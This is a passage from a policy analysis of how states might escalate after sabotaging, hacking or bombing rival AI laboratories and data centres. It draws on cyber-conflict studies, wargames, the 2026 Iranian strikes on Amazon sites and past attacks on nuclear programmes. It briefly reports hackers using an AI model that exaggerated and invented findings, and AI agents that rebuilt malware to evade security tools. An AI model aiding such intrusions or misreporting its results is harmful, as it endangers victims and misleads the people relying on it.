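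An AI developer could in one respect recover faster than Iran did, because developers save copies of a model as it trains and can return to the last sound copy once they notice corruption. Sabotage that stays hidden for three weeks sets the developer back about three weeks of training, plus the time spent finding the cause. The saboteur therefore gains most by keeping the sabotage hidden as long as possible, which also makes it useless as a signal.

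### What rivals have done after cyberattacks

Iran's restraint was fairly typical. Brandon Valeriano and colleagues surveyed cyber incidents and responses between rival states from 2000 to 2014. According to Borghard and Lonergan, the rivals tended to respond only to the milder incidents, and usually with something within one step of the original in severity. In *The Cyber Escalation Fallacy*, a 2022 article in Foreign Affairs, Erica Lonergan (who previously published as Erica Borghard) found hundreds of incidents between countries with long histories of tension, none of which had escalated to war. North Korea alone had made at least four major attacks on South Korea, including one in 2013 that disrupted financial and media companies.

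Borghard and Lonergan name two rare cases in which a state answered hacking with bombs or missiles: American drone strikes against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither use of force escalated the wider conflict. But both targeted armed groups with little ability to escalate in response, so they are weak evidence of how one nuclear power would treat another.

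Why has hacking not escalated more? Borghard and Lonergan offer four reasons:

- **Access.** A state that wants to hit back hard may not have access to anything important at the time, and a software update can close a way in within minutes.
- **Effects.** The results of a cyberattack are uncertain and often small.
- **Trade-offs.** Using secret access may expose it, and the state then loses a source of intelligence.
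- **Proportion.** Bombing a country in reply to a limited and perhaps temporary loss seldom seems worthwhile.

This account of past behaviour is persuasive, but the data behind it are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if 300 comparable incidents had produced no war, the chance of war from each could still be as high as about 1 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Few of those incidents threatened anything a government thought vital, so they may be a poor guide to attacks that do. The data also leave out whatever both sides have kept secret, including any retaliation.

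### Do people answer a hack as they would a bomb?

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the means of attack matters when the damage is the same. They wrote in Good Authority, a political science site, that they had surveyed almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labour market. Each participant read about an attack on critical US infrastructure. The researchers varied how serious the consequences were and whether the attackers used computers, aircraft or nuclear weapons.

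When survey respondents considered an attack that killed thousands of people, 42 per cent were willing to retaliate with air strikes if it was a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent if it was a conventional attack and 62 per cent if it was nuclear. A 2019 article by Kreps and Schneider reported the same reluctance to retaliate against cyberattacks. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of public support for retaliation, notes that the reason remains unclear. People may doubt that the hackers can be identified with certainty, or may find it hard to imagine a cyberattack killing thousands.

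The 13-point gap between a cyberattack and a conventional one is evidence that people see a threshold between the two. But about two in five respondents still supported air strikes in reply to a cyberattack, so the threshold is not firm. The respondents were also members of the public with nothing at risk, and they were judging a single event. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes another survey experiment, with 800 people, in which restraint was stronger. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18 per cent wanted an offensive cyber operation.

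### The danger of a good way in

Wargames put people under more pressure than surveys do. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams at the US Naval War College, Stanford and elsewhere, including Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

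The researchers randomly assigned teams to have an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. Teams with an exploit learned that they had a secret way to cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Teams with a vulnerability learned that the neighbour could do the same to them. The briefings described the attack as likely to succeed but did not say how long its effects would last.

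No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 per cent of the teams with only an exploit did, as did 11 per cent of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. No team without an exploit did, including those with only a vulnerability. Many theorists would expect the vulnerable teams to be the most dangerous, since they might lose their weapons if they waited. But players with only a vulnerability often said it made them more cautious, because they could not be sure their weapons would work.

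The players trusted their exploits much more than the briefing justified. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, and just over 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that planned campaigns to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 relied on the exploit, in 19 cases together with attacks by other means. Yet many players thought hacking the neighbour's nuclear command was a mild option because it was covert. Some teams responded to the vulnerability by giving junior commanders authority to launch, or by automating the launch, which makes an accidental war more likely.

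The nuclear results rest on few cases. With 115 teams in four groups, 21 per cent of one group is only about six teams. The teams also had no live opponent, so the game could show what they planned but not how a series of moves and replies would have unfolded. Still, it is the largest experiment of its kind, and advisers should shift some of their attention from the victim's fear to the attacker's confidence. Officials who believe they can disable a rival's AI programme at will may take greater risks elsewhere, even though the attempt to disable it may fail.

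### Why restraint may not carry over to AI

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that a hack can release pressure in ordinary times, because it is temporary and covert and kills nobody. In an acute crisis, when leaders think war is likely anyway, the same capability may seem most valuable in an early surprise attack. If so, years of restraint are weak evidence of how states would act in such a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* similarly notes that no one has yet seen cyber operations used in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals.

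An intrusion's place on the ladder also depends on its target. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) warned that a nuclear-armed state might mistake spying on its networks for an attack on its nuclear forces, and feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. The vulnerable teams in Schneider's game did not behave this way, which counts against Acton's fear, although they had hours to talk and were in no real danger.

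Frontier AI could become a target of this kind if leaders come to believe that one model would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Two of Borghard and Lonergan's four reasons for restraint would then weaken, because both depend on cyberattacks doing limited harm. A government that thought it had lost the race because of a corrupted training run would not regard the harm as limited. A third reason, that access takes time to gain, may also weaken because AI can now do much of the slow work of finding a way in.

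A state with a spy in its rival's laboratory can use that access for sabotage or preserve it to keep gathering intelligence. For most of a race, it has good reason to preserve it, because it learns more by watching than it would gain by breaking something. Sabotage would become tempting near the end, when the rival is about to finish the decisive model and the state has little left to learn but much to gain by stopping it. The victim would know that an intruder who had been harmless for two years would be most dangerous in the final month.

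The importance of all this depends on whether leaders really believe that one model could be decisive. If they do not, the record since 2000 remains the best guide, and it points to patience. But it is a poor guide to how a government that does believe this would react to finding an intruder in its most important training run during a confrontation over Taiwan.

The layout of networks may also affect the risk of escalation. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised command systems, though efficient, can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while systems that are entangled with one another raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. Like a centralised command system, an AI programme that depends on one huge training cluster gives a saboteur a single target.

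### Spying, access and copying in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. The AI often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its work.

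Anthropic banned the accounts, told the victims and brought in the authorities. China's foreign ministry responded that the company had no evidence and that China opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. The campaign belongs on step 1. Using an AI to spy does not by itself move the campaign higher, but it lets one group attempt many more intrusions, and victims may read a sudden increase as preparation for something larger.

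AI also makes it harder to work out who is responsible for an operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its tools whenever security software recognised them. It also describes criminals and lone activists running campaigns that until recently would have required many skilled people. Anthropic's investigators therefore no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. Leaders in Beijing or Washington will be wrong more often if they blame each other because they think only a state could have carried out an attack.

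The intrusions by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, are harder to place on the ladder. The group gained lasting access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems. US agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis, since they hold few secrets worth stealing. In February 2024 the agencies said the hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years. The FBI removed the group's malware from hundreds of routers, and the government published warnings and technical advice. Beijing publicly denied involvement. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as an admission and a warning.

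If the Americans understood correctly, the access had become a signal, like troops massed on a border. The AI ladder has no rung for this, because the hackers have gone beyond collecting information but have not yet damaged anything. A government drawing its own ladder should add a rung between espionage and sabotage for access that would be useful mainly in an attack. Such access matters for AI because data centres rely on the same power grids.

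The loudest dispute of 2026 was over distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model to imitate the output of a more capable one. A company can do this to a competitor's model by sending it huge numbers of questions, without breaking into the competitor's systems. In July, senior US officials said that Chinese firms could face investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions for distilling American models. AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) describes the Chinese commerce ministry's angry response. Beijing in turn accused American firms of training models on Chinese examples, as AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports.

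On 8 September the NSA and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). The Chinese commerce ministry then called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies use too, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). On 10 September Anthropic said it had disrupted copying by seven laboratories based in China (Reuters, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

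Washington calls distillation theft on an industrial scale, while Beijing calls it ordinary business. On the AI ladder, it falls below step 1 when the copier only uses the model as a customer would, even if that breaks the owner's rules. The responses have stayed low on the ladder too. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese company on its export blacklist over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile changed its products to make copying harder. Despite the dispute, the two governments agreed in September to set up their channel for AI incidents.

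### Red Kraken

On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game with members of two committees of the US House of Representatives. CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after the AI agent that played China. Its makers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with China effectively quarantining Taiwan and preparing cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces would need.

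Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten areas. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI, such as the software that organises shipments. A side won an area if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

The American team began by spreading its defences widely, so Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software and services that link shippers to the military. In the last move it shifted from disrupting operations to corrupting the information that people used to make decisions, targeting the data that AI systems used to forecast demand and route cargo.

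CSIS concluded that Beijing could gain from causing delay and doubt without doing much permanent damage. A three-day delay might matter a great deal while American leaders were still working out whether China was sending a signal or starting a war. The attacks on ports would be step 3 if aimed at an AI programme, while quietly corrupting data would be closer to step 2.

Because the American players defended but did not strike back, the game provides no evidence about whether such attacks would lead to war. CSIS recommends that later games vary the risk of escalation. An agent trained on past Chinese operations may also be better at reproducing China's past behavior than at predicting what its leaders would do in a new situation.

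| Case | Place on the AI ladder | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Step 2, moving towards step 3 once exposed | Repairs, then cyberattacks on banks and an oil company |
| AI-run espionage, 2025 | Step 1 | Banned accounts and warnings to victims; Chinese denial |
| Volt Typhoon | Between steps 1 and 2 | Public warnings and removal of malware; Chinese denial |
| Distillation, 2026 | Below step 1 | Accusations, threats of sanctions and counter-threats |
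| Red Kraken (game) | Steps 2 and 3 | Defence only |

### Judging an intruder in a laboratory

Stealing a model's weights is more serious than distilling it, because the thief gets the model itself and not an imitation. Anyone with enough access to copy the weights might also have been able to alter them, so the laboratory has to ask whether it can still trust its model. It may halt training for weeks to check, so an operation meant as spying could cause much of the disruption that sabotage would.

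The victim's officials should ask what the intruders could have changed as well as what they read. They should also find out when the access began, since an intrusion that predates the crisis by two years is weak evidence of an imminent attack. Someone who knows how common such intrusions are should brief the leaders in person. If there is time to remove the intruders and return to a sound copy of the model, the victim loses little by waiting for better evidence.

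Officials also have more choices than hacking back or doing nothing. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) sets out questions to guide government decisions on AI-enabled cyberattacks, covering diplomacy, law enforcement, finance and trade as well as military and intelligence action. Officials could at least show the rival where the limit lies by protesting privately, naming the network and demanding that the intruder leave. This would also reveal that they had found the intruder, so they should first decide whether they would rather keep watching it.

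## Judging physical attacks on data centres

*Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the first documented case of an armed force deliberately attacking commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A physical attack on a data centre is step 4 of the AI ladder. Iran attacked on the second day of a war that was not about AI, so the case is a poor guide to what would follow if a state bombed an AI laboratory in peacetime. Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer comparison.

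### The strikes on Amazon

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three separate availability zones, each with its own power, cooling and networks. If one zone fails, the others should take over. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* points out that this design can survive the loss of one zone but not an attack on several at once. In the UAE, drones knocked out two of the three zones. In Bahrain, a drone that came down nearby damaged one facility.

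AWS confirmed the drone strikes about 36 hours after the first impact, according to the company's own updates, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). In an early notice quoted by 404 Media, AWS said that "objects" had struck a UAE data centre at about 4.30 pm local time. The next morning it attributed the trouble in Bahrain to a local power fault. Missiles and drones were falling across the Gulf, so few people can have had much doubt about the cause. In peacetime, a government might spend those 36 hours unsure whether its laboratory had been attacked or had caught fire because of an electrical fault.

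About 60 services failed, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The failures affected several of the UAE's largest banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing app Careem. The disruption stayed fairly local, though. In *Iran's revenge*, Chan (2026) contrasts it with earlier AWS software faults that caused outages worldwide.

The damage lasted much longer than AWS first expected. On 2 March it expected restoring power in Bahrain to take at least a day. On 30 April neither the Bahrain region nor the UAE region could support customers' applications (Tech Newsday, 2026, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*). On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. By then most customers were running again in other regions, using backups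 or copies (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The first strikes may not have caused all of the damage. On 23 March Amazon said that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*), and Iran later claimed several attacks there.

### Iran's reasons and its later threats

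Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, cites a statement from Iran's Fars news agency that the aim was to identify what the sites did for the enemy's armed forces and intelligence services. It is unclear how bombing a site would achieve that. The statement was about the Bahrain facility, the only one of the three that no drone hit directly.

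RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the data centres it struck. It suggests that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life and warn anyone who supports the US military, and that any damage to military computing would have been a bonus. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal study, found no public evidence that any of the warring states used these data centres for military purposes. US rules generally require cloud contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on American bases.

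The threats widened about ten days after the strikes, when the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. On 2 April the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site, and called this a "first practical warning". The Express Tribune's *IRGC says 'attacked, destroyed' Amazon cloud computing centre in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Guards threatened to punish other companies much more severely if assassinations of Iranians continued. Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai* records that they also claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which the UAE denied. Days later Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data centre in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and other American companies.

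Fighting stopped in the spring and resumed in July. On 21 July the Guards again claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site, this time with cruise missiles, in retaliation for a US strike on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for the claim at the time. The cloud region had already been offline for months, so an outage could not confirm the claim. Bahrain said it had intercepted Iranian attacks but did not specify the targets or any damage, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*.

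Any American response to the strikes on Amazon is hard to identify because US forces were already bombing Iran. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, suspended billing and began replacing equipment. The UAE is considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. OpenAI had not signed a lease for its share of a huge computing complex in the UAE well over a year after announcing it. Iran may have had some success if it wanted to make the Gulf look risky for AI, although the war threatened much more than data centres.

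### What the Gulf case leaves open

The strikes are good evidence that large data centres are vulnerable. They are hard to hide, and their fences and guards are there to stop intruders, not drones. An attacker may not need to hit the computers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Jeremy Kahn quotes, notes that destroying some of the cooling equipment can take a whole site offline.

The case is much weaker evidence about escalation. Iran was also hitting airports, hotels and oil facilities, and its enemies had just killed its supreme leader, so it had little reason to fear that bombing a data centre would start a war. A state that bombed a laboratory in peacetime would be starting a war, or at least inviting one, and the victim's leaders would have to decide how to respond to that act alone.

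The sites also ran general cloud services. A bank can restart its software on spare servers in another country, as most of Amazon's customers did. A laboratory that lost its training chips would struggle to do the same, because few companies have that many idle chips. Destroying a training site could therefore set its owner back more than losing a cloud region set back Amazon's customers, even if every copy of the model survived.

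### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have sometimes bombed nuclear facilities, with varied results, to stop a rival from gaining a new source of national power. This is also the usual motive for attacking data centres in scenarios about AI.

| Case | Delay | Retaliation | Did the target try harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Disputed; the reactor never ran | None against Israel at the time | Yes, in secret |
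| Syria, 2007 | Apparently permanent | None | No known attempt |
| Iran, 2025 | From a few months to two years, in US estimates | Missiles at Israel and at a US base in Qatar | Unclear |
| China, 1960s (no attack) | None | None | Not applicable |

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not strike back. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid made the Iraqi government more determined to build nuclear weapons and set off a secret programme that had not existed before. By her account, Iraq still had its scientists and was on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later. The programme ended only after the 1991 Gulf War and years of inspections.

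The Syrian raid is the clearest success. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared away the remains and did not retaliate. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, which probably made it easier for Syrian leaders to hold back. The programme also depended on a single building and a foreign supplier. A country that had imported one large cluster of AI chips and could not get more would be in a similar position, but the United States and China are not.

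In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing around 30 people. It also fired at an American air base in Qatar, but gave advance warning, and nobody there died. It then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which makes it hard to know what it has done since. The United States and Israel went back to war with Iran only eight months after the first campaign. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) reported that by July 2026 Iran was building a concrete roof to protect a facility at Parchin, a military complex with possible links to nuclear weapons work, from future strikes.

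The United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear facilities under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, but held back. In 1963 American officials sounded out Moscow about acting together, but Moscow was not interested. A State Department study had argued that China could rebuild within a few years, and that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power less than many feared. In September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather accept a Chinese nuclear test than attack without provocation. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the episode in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

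China tested its bomb that October. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but the fallout showed that it used enriched uranium, so an attack based on their analysis might have missed the most important facilities. The war that some officials feared did not come, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later. The case shows that leaders can badly overestimate the danger of letting a rival succeed, though one good outcome doesn't prove that restraint is always wise.

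Four cases are too few to show how often attacks work. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It includes plans that leaders rejected, so it covers decisions like Johnson's, which a list of attacks alone would leave out. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they had fought the other state before, when that state's government was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policies.

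All three conditions would apply if Washington were considering an attack on a Chinese AI programme. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, China is an autocracy, and the two countries disagree about a great deal. However, it would be a mistake to estimate the probability of an attack from this, because Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on states without nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran could do limited harm in return. China and the United States could destroy each other's cities, which should make their leaders more cautious than past attacks on nuclear programmes alone would suggest. The decision to launch a preventive strike also depends on what leaders expect to happen if they wait.

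### When a data centre is a military objective

The law of war allows a state at war to attack military objectives but not civilian objects. A data centre is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security explains that the building itself must be in military use, or the armed forces must be planning to use it, so a company's contract with an army is not enough. Storing intelligence or running a targeting system would count as military use, but storing personnel files for park rangers would not.

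The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt about whether a site is military must treat it as civilian. It cannot attack first and find out the site's use later, so the reason Fars gave would not make the strikes lawful. If the Amazon sites were neither in military use nor almost certain to be, Iran broke the law by attacking them. Attackers will often be in doubt, because cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients and can move work between sites. The digital-rights organisation SMEX goes further and argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all, though it also wants governments and companies to take precautions to prevent them from becoming lawful targets.

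When one building serves both an army and a bank, the whole building can be a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must then count damage to the civilian servers inside as a separate harm. Just Security attributes to the United States and Israel the view that it need not. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count this damage, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. On this view, the attacker would also have to consider less harmful methods, such as a cyberattack on the military servers alone. If copies of the military data exist elsewhere, bombing one site gains less and so justifies less civilian harm.

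A data centre used for AI training is a military objective only if it is contributing to military action now or the armed forces plan to use it. Having once trained a model that an army now uses is not enough. A site that is updating a targeting model during a war would probably qualify. The main reason anyone would attack a laboratory in peacetime is the fear that it might one day produce a decisive weapon, but a rival's fear of this probably would not make a commercial laboratory a military objective, because the contribution must be more than speculative.

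Attacking a site that passes this test can still be illegal, because preventive war usually violates the United Nations Charter. An adviser should get separate legal answers on whether the state may use force at all and whether it may hit that site.

### Assessing a particular site

An assessor should first estimate how much of the rival's programme is at the site. Suppose a laboratory has 90 days of training left, using all of its chips. If an attack destroys a fifth of them and the rest can take over, the training will take about 113 days, a delay of just over three weeks. If the attack destroys three-fifths, the training will take 225 days, a delay of about four and a half months. These figures are rough, because chips spread over several sites may work together less efficiently, which would lengthen the delay, while borrowed or newly bought chips would shorten it. An attacker who destroys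 one site out of five will probably start a war and delay the rival by less than a month.

The effect of an attack also depends on what survives it. A laboratory with copies of the model weights elsewhere can resume training, and surviving researchers can rebuild, perhaps in secret and with more money, as Iraq's scientists did. Attacking while many of them are at work might cause a longer delay, but it would also kill civilians, whom the law generally protects unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Those deaths would make retaliation much more likely. The attacker would also know less about its rival afterwards, because the rival will hide its next site better and the attacker may lose the access it used to find the first one.

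The assessor also has to find out who else depends on the site. A data centre that trains AI models may also run hospital software, and an outage could harm people in countries that have no part in the dispute. RUSI observes that most governments do not know in detail which of their critical services depend on which data centres. An attacker is unlikely to know more about another country's services than that country's government does, so the attacker's estimate of civilian harm should have a wide margin of error. Building training sites far from cities would reduce some of this harm, but not the harm to distant users.

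A site's location may matter as much as its contents. Just Security concludes that Iran began armed conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain by bombing targets there other than American bases. UNIDIR warns that armed forces may come to rely on computing in neutral countries, which could draw those countries into a war. Attackers might consider an American-owned AI site in Abu Dhabi a less provocative target than one in Texas. Washington might see little difference if the site held a large share of an American company's chips, and it would also have to consider what it owed the UAE.

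The data centres that are easiest to justify attacking legally may also be the most dangerous to attack. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a lawyer quoted in The Intercept (2026), considers a data centre a lawful target if it serves only or mainly military purposes. Microsoft runs cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon from data centres in Iowa and Virginia. In a war, an enemy would have a much stronger legal case for bombing these than a commercial site in the Gulf, but it would be attacking the American homeland.

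## Estimating when a rival would strike first

Bombing a rival's data centre may gain only a few weeks and start a war, but leaders might still order it if they think waiting would be worse. To estimate how close they are to ordering a strike, an adviser has to work out what they expect to happen if they do nothing.

### A promise the rising state cannot make

James Fearon, a political scientist who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight at all. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A declining state may fight even if it expects no attack, because its rival cannot guarantee the terms it will offer once it is stronger.

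Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several apparently different causes of war to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. The rising state can compensate the declining state along the way if power shifts slowly, but if it shifts all at once, the rising state may be unable to offer enough today to make up for what the declining state will lose.

Suppose two states have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight now, the winner takes both. The declining state would win with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 0.2 in damage from the war, so war is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 to the declining state.

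The value of peace to the declining state depends on what the rival concedes. This year the rival can concede at most the whole prize, worth 1. Next year it will concede only as much as the declining state could gain by fighting then. If the declining state's chance of winning has dropped to 0.1 by then, fighting would be worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the rival can keep everything. Peace is then worth at most 1, so the declining state attacks now. If its chance drops only to 0.7, fighting next year would be worth 0.5, and the rival has to offer at least that. Peace can then be worth 1.5, so the declining state has no reason to attack. The break-even point is a 0.6 chance of winning next year.

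Even in the first case, both states would prefer a deal to war. If the rival gave up this year's prize and half of next year's, the declining state would get 1.5 and the rival 0.5, while war would bring the rival only 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.2. But next year the rival could keep the whole prize without a fight, so the declining state does not believe the offer.

The last two rows of the table change one number each from the first row.

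| Chance of winning now | Chance next year | Cost of war | Value of war now | Best possible peace | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | No |

In the third row, war would do the declining state so much damage that it would rather lose next year's prize than fight, which is roughly how nuclear weapons restrain leaders. In the fourth, the state is already too weak to risk war. A first strike becomes a danger when a state is strong now, expects to be weak later and thinks it could bear the losses of a war.

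Peace in the last three rows also depends on the rival making generous concessions now. In the third row, for instance, it has to give up at least nine-tenths of this year's prize. A country that pulled ahead in AI and conceded nothing elsewhere could provoke an attack that concessions might have prevented.

### Striking on a suspicion

The two-year example assumes that both governments know how far power will shift. With AI they would be guessing, and a strike might hit a project that was never going to change anything. As a rough rule, a strike pays when:

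(belief that the rival's project brings dominance) × (chance the strike stops it) × (loss from domination) > (chance of major war) × (loss from war)

Suppose leaders put both losses at 100, and think bombing has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 20 per cent chance of starting a major war. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 100 = 20. If they see a 20 per cent chance that the project would bring dominance, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, and they hold back. If they raise that estimate to 60 per cent, the left-hand side is 30, and they strike. A persuasive intelligence briefing or a chief executive's boast to investors could raise the estimate even if the rival has done nothing in between.

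Leaders can also choose a milder act. Suppose covert sabotage has only a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 3 per cent chance of starting a major war. The table shows the expected gain from each act minus the expected loss from war.

| Belief that the project brings dominance | Bombing | Covert sabotage | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −15 | −1 | Neither |
| 20% | −10 | +1 | Sabotage |
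| 40% | 0 | +5 | Sabotage |
| 60% | +10 | +9 | Bombing, narrowly |
| 80% | +20 | +13 | Bombing |

With these numbers, leaders would escalate as they grew more alarmed, starting sabotage at a belief of 15 per cent and switching to bombing at about 57 per cent. A rival that has turned from spying to sabotage may therefore have become more worried about losing the race, not just more reckless.

The rule is crude. It assumes a raid either stops a project or leaves it untouched, although a raid may only delay it. If a programme is spread over many sites, the chance of stopping it could be close to zero, and bombing would then not be worthwhile however much the rival feared the programme. The rule also ignores the chance that war will come anyway, which would strengthen the case for striking. Nor does it count the risk that a failed strike will make the other side try harder, which would weaken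 that case.

A state can also choose whether to pursue a dangerous project, and may be able to hide it. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro found that peace holds if a state's military investments are fully visible, because the threat of preventive war deters any investment large enough to justify such a war. A state that can hide its investments may be tempted to conceal its new power until it is too late for a rival to stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

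They also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that is not arming. The threat of a cheap, reliable strike discourages most states from arming, but having that option also tempts the attacker to act on weak evidence. Better tools for attacking AI programmes could therefore lead to more mistaken attacks.

Such a mistake could easily happen. Suppose American officials see a 20 per cent chance that China has a hidden project that would bring dominance. Satellites then detect a surge in electricity use at a remote site, which the officials would expect 80 per cent of the time if the project existed and 20 per cent of the time if it did not. In 100 such situations, the surge would appear in 16 of the 20 with a project and 16 of the 80 without one, so officials who see it should put the chance of a project at 50 per cent. That is above the 40 per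 cent at which bombing becomes the better option, yet half of all strikes on such evidence would hit a country with no such project.

Waiting for better evidence often makes sense, but only while a strike could still work. If leaders think there is a 60 per cent chance that the project is dangerous, bombing now brings an expected gain of 10. Suppose that in a month they would know for certain. They would then strike only if the project was dangerous, for a gain of 30, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 if a strike would still work by then. If the chance that it would no longer work is above 44 per cent, waiting is worth less than 10, and they do better to strike at once. An adviser who tells leaders that a strike will soon stop working may therefore influence the decision more than one who tells them the project is dangerous.

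### What studies of AI suggest

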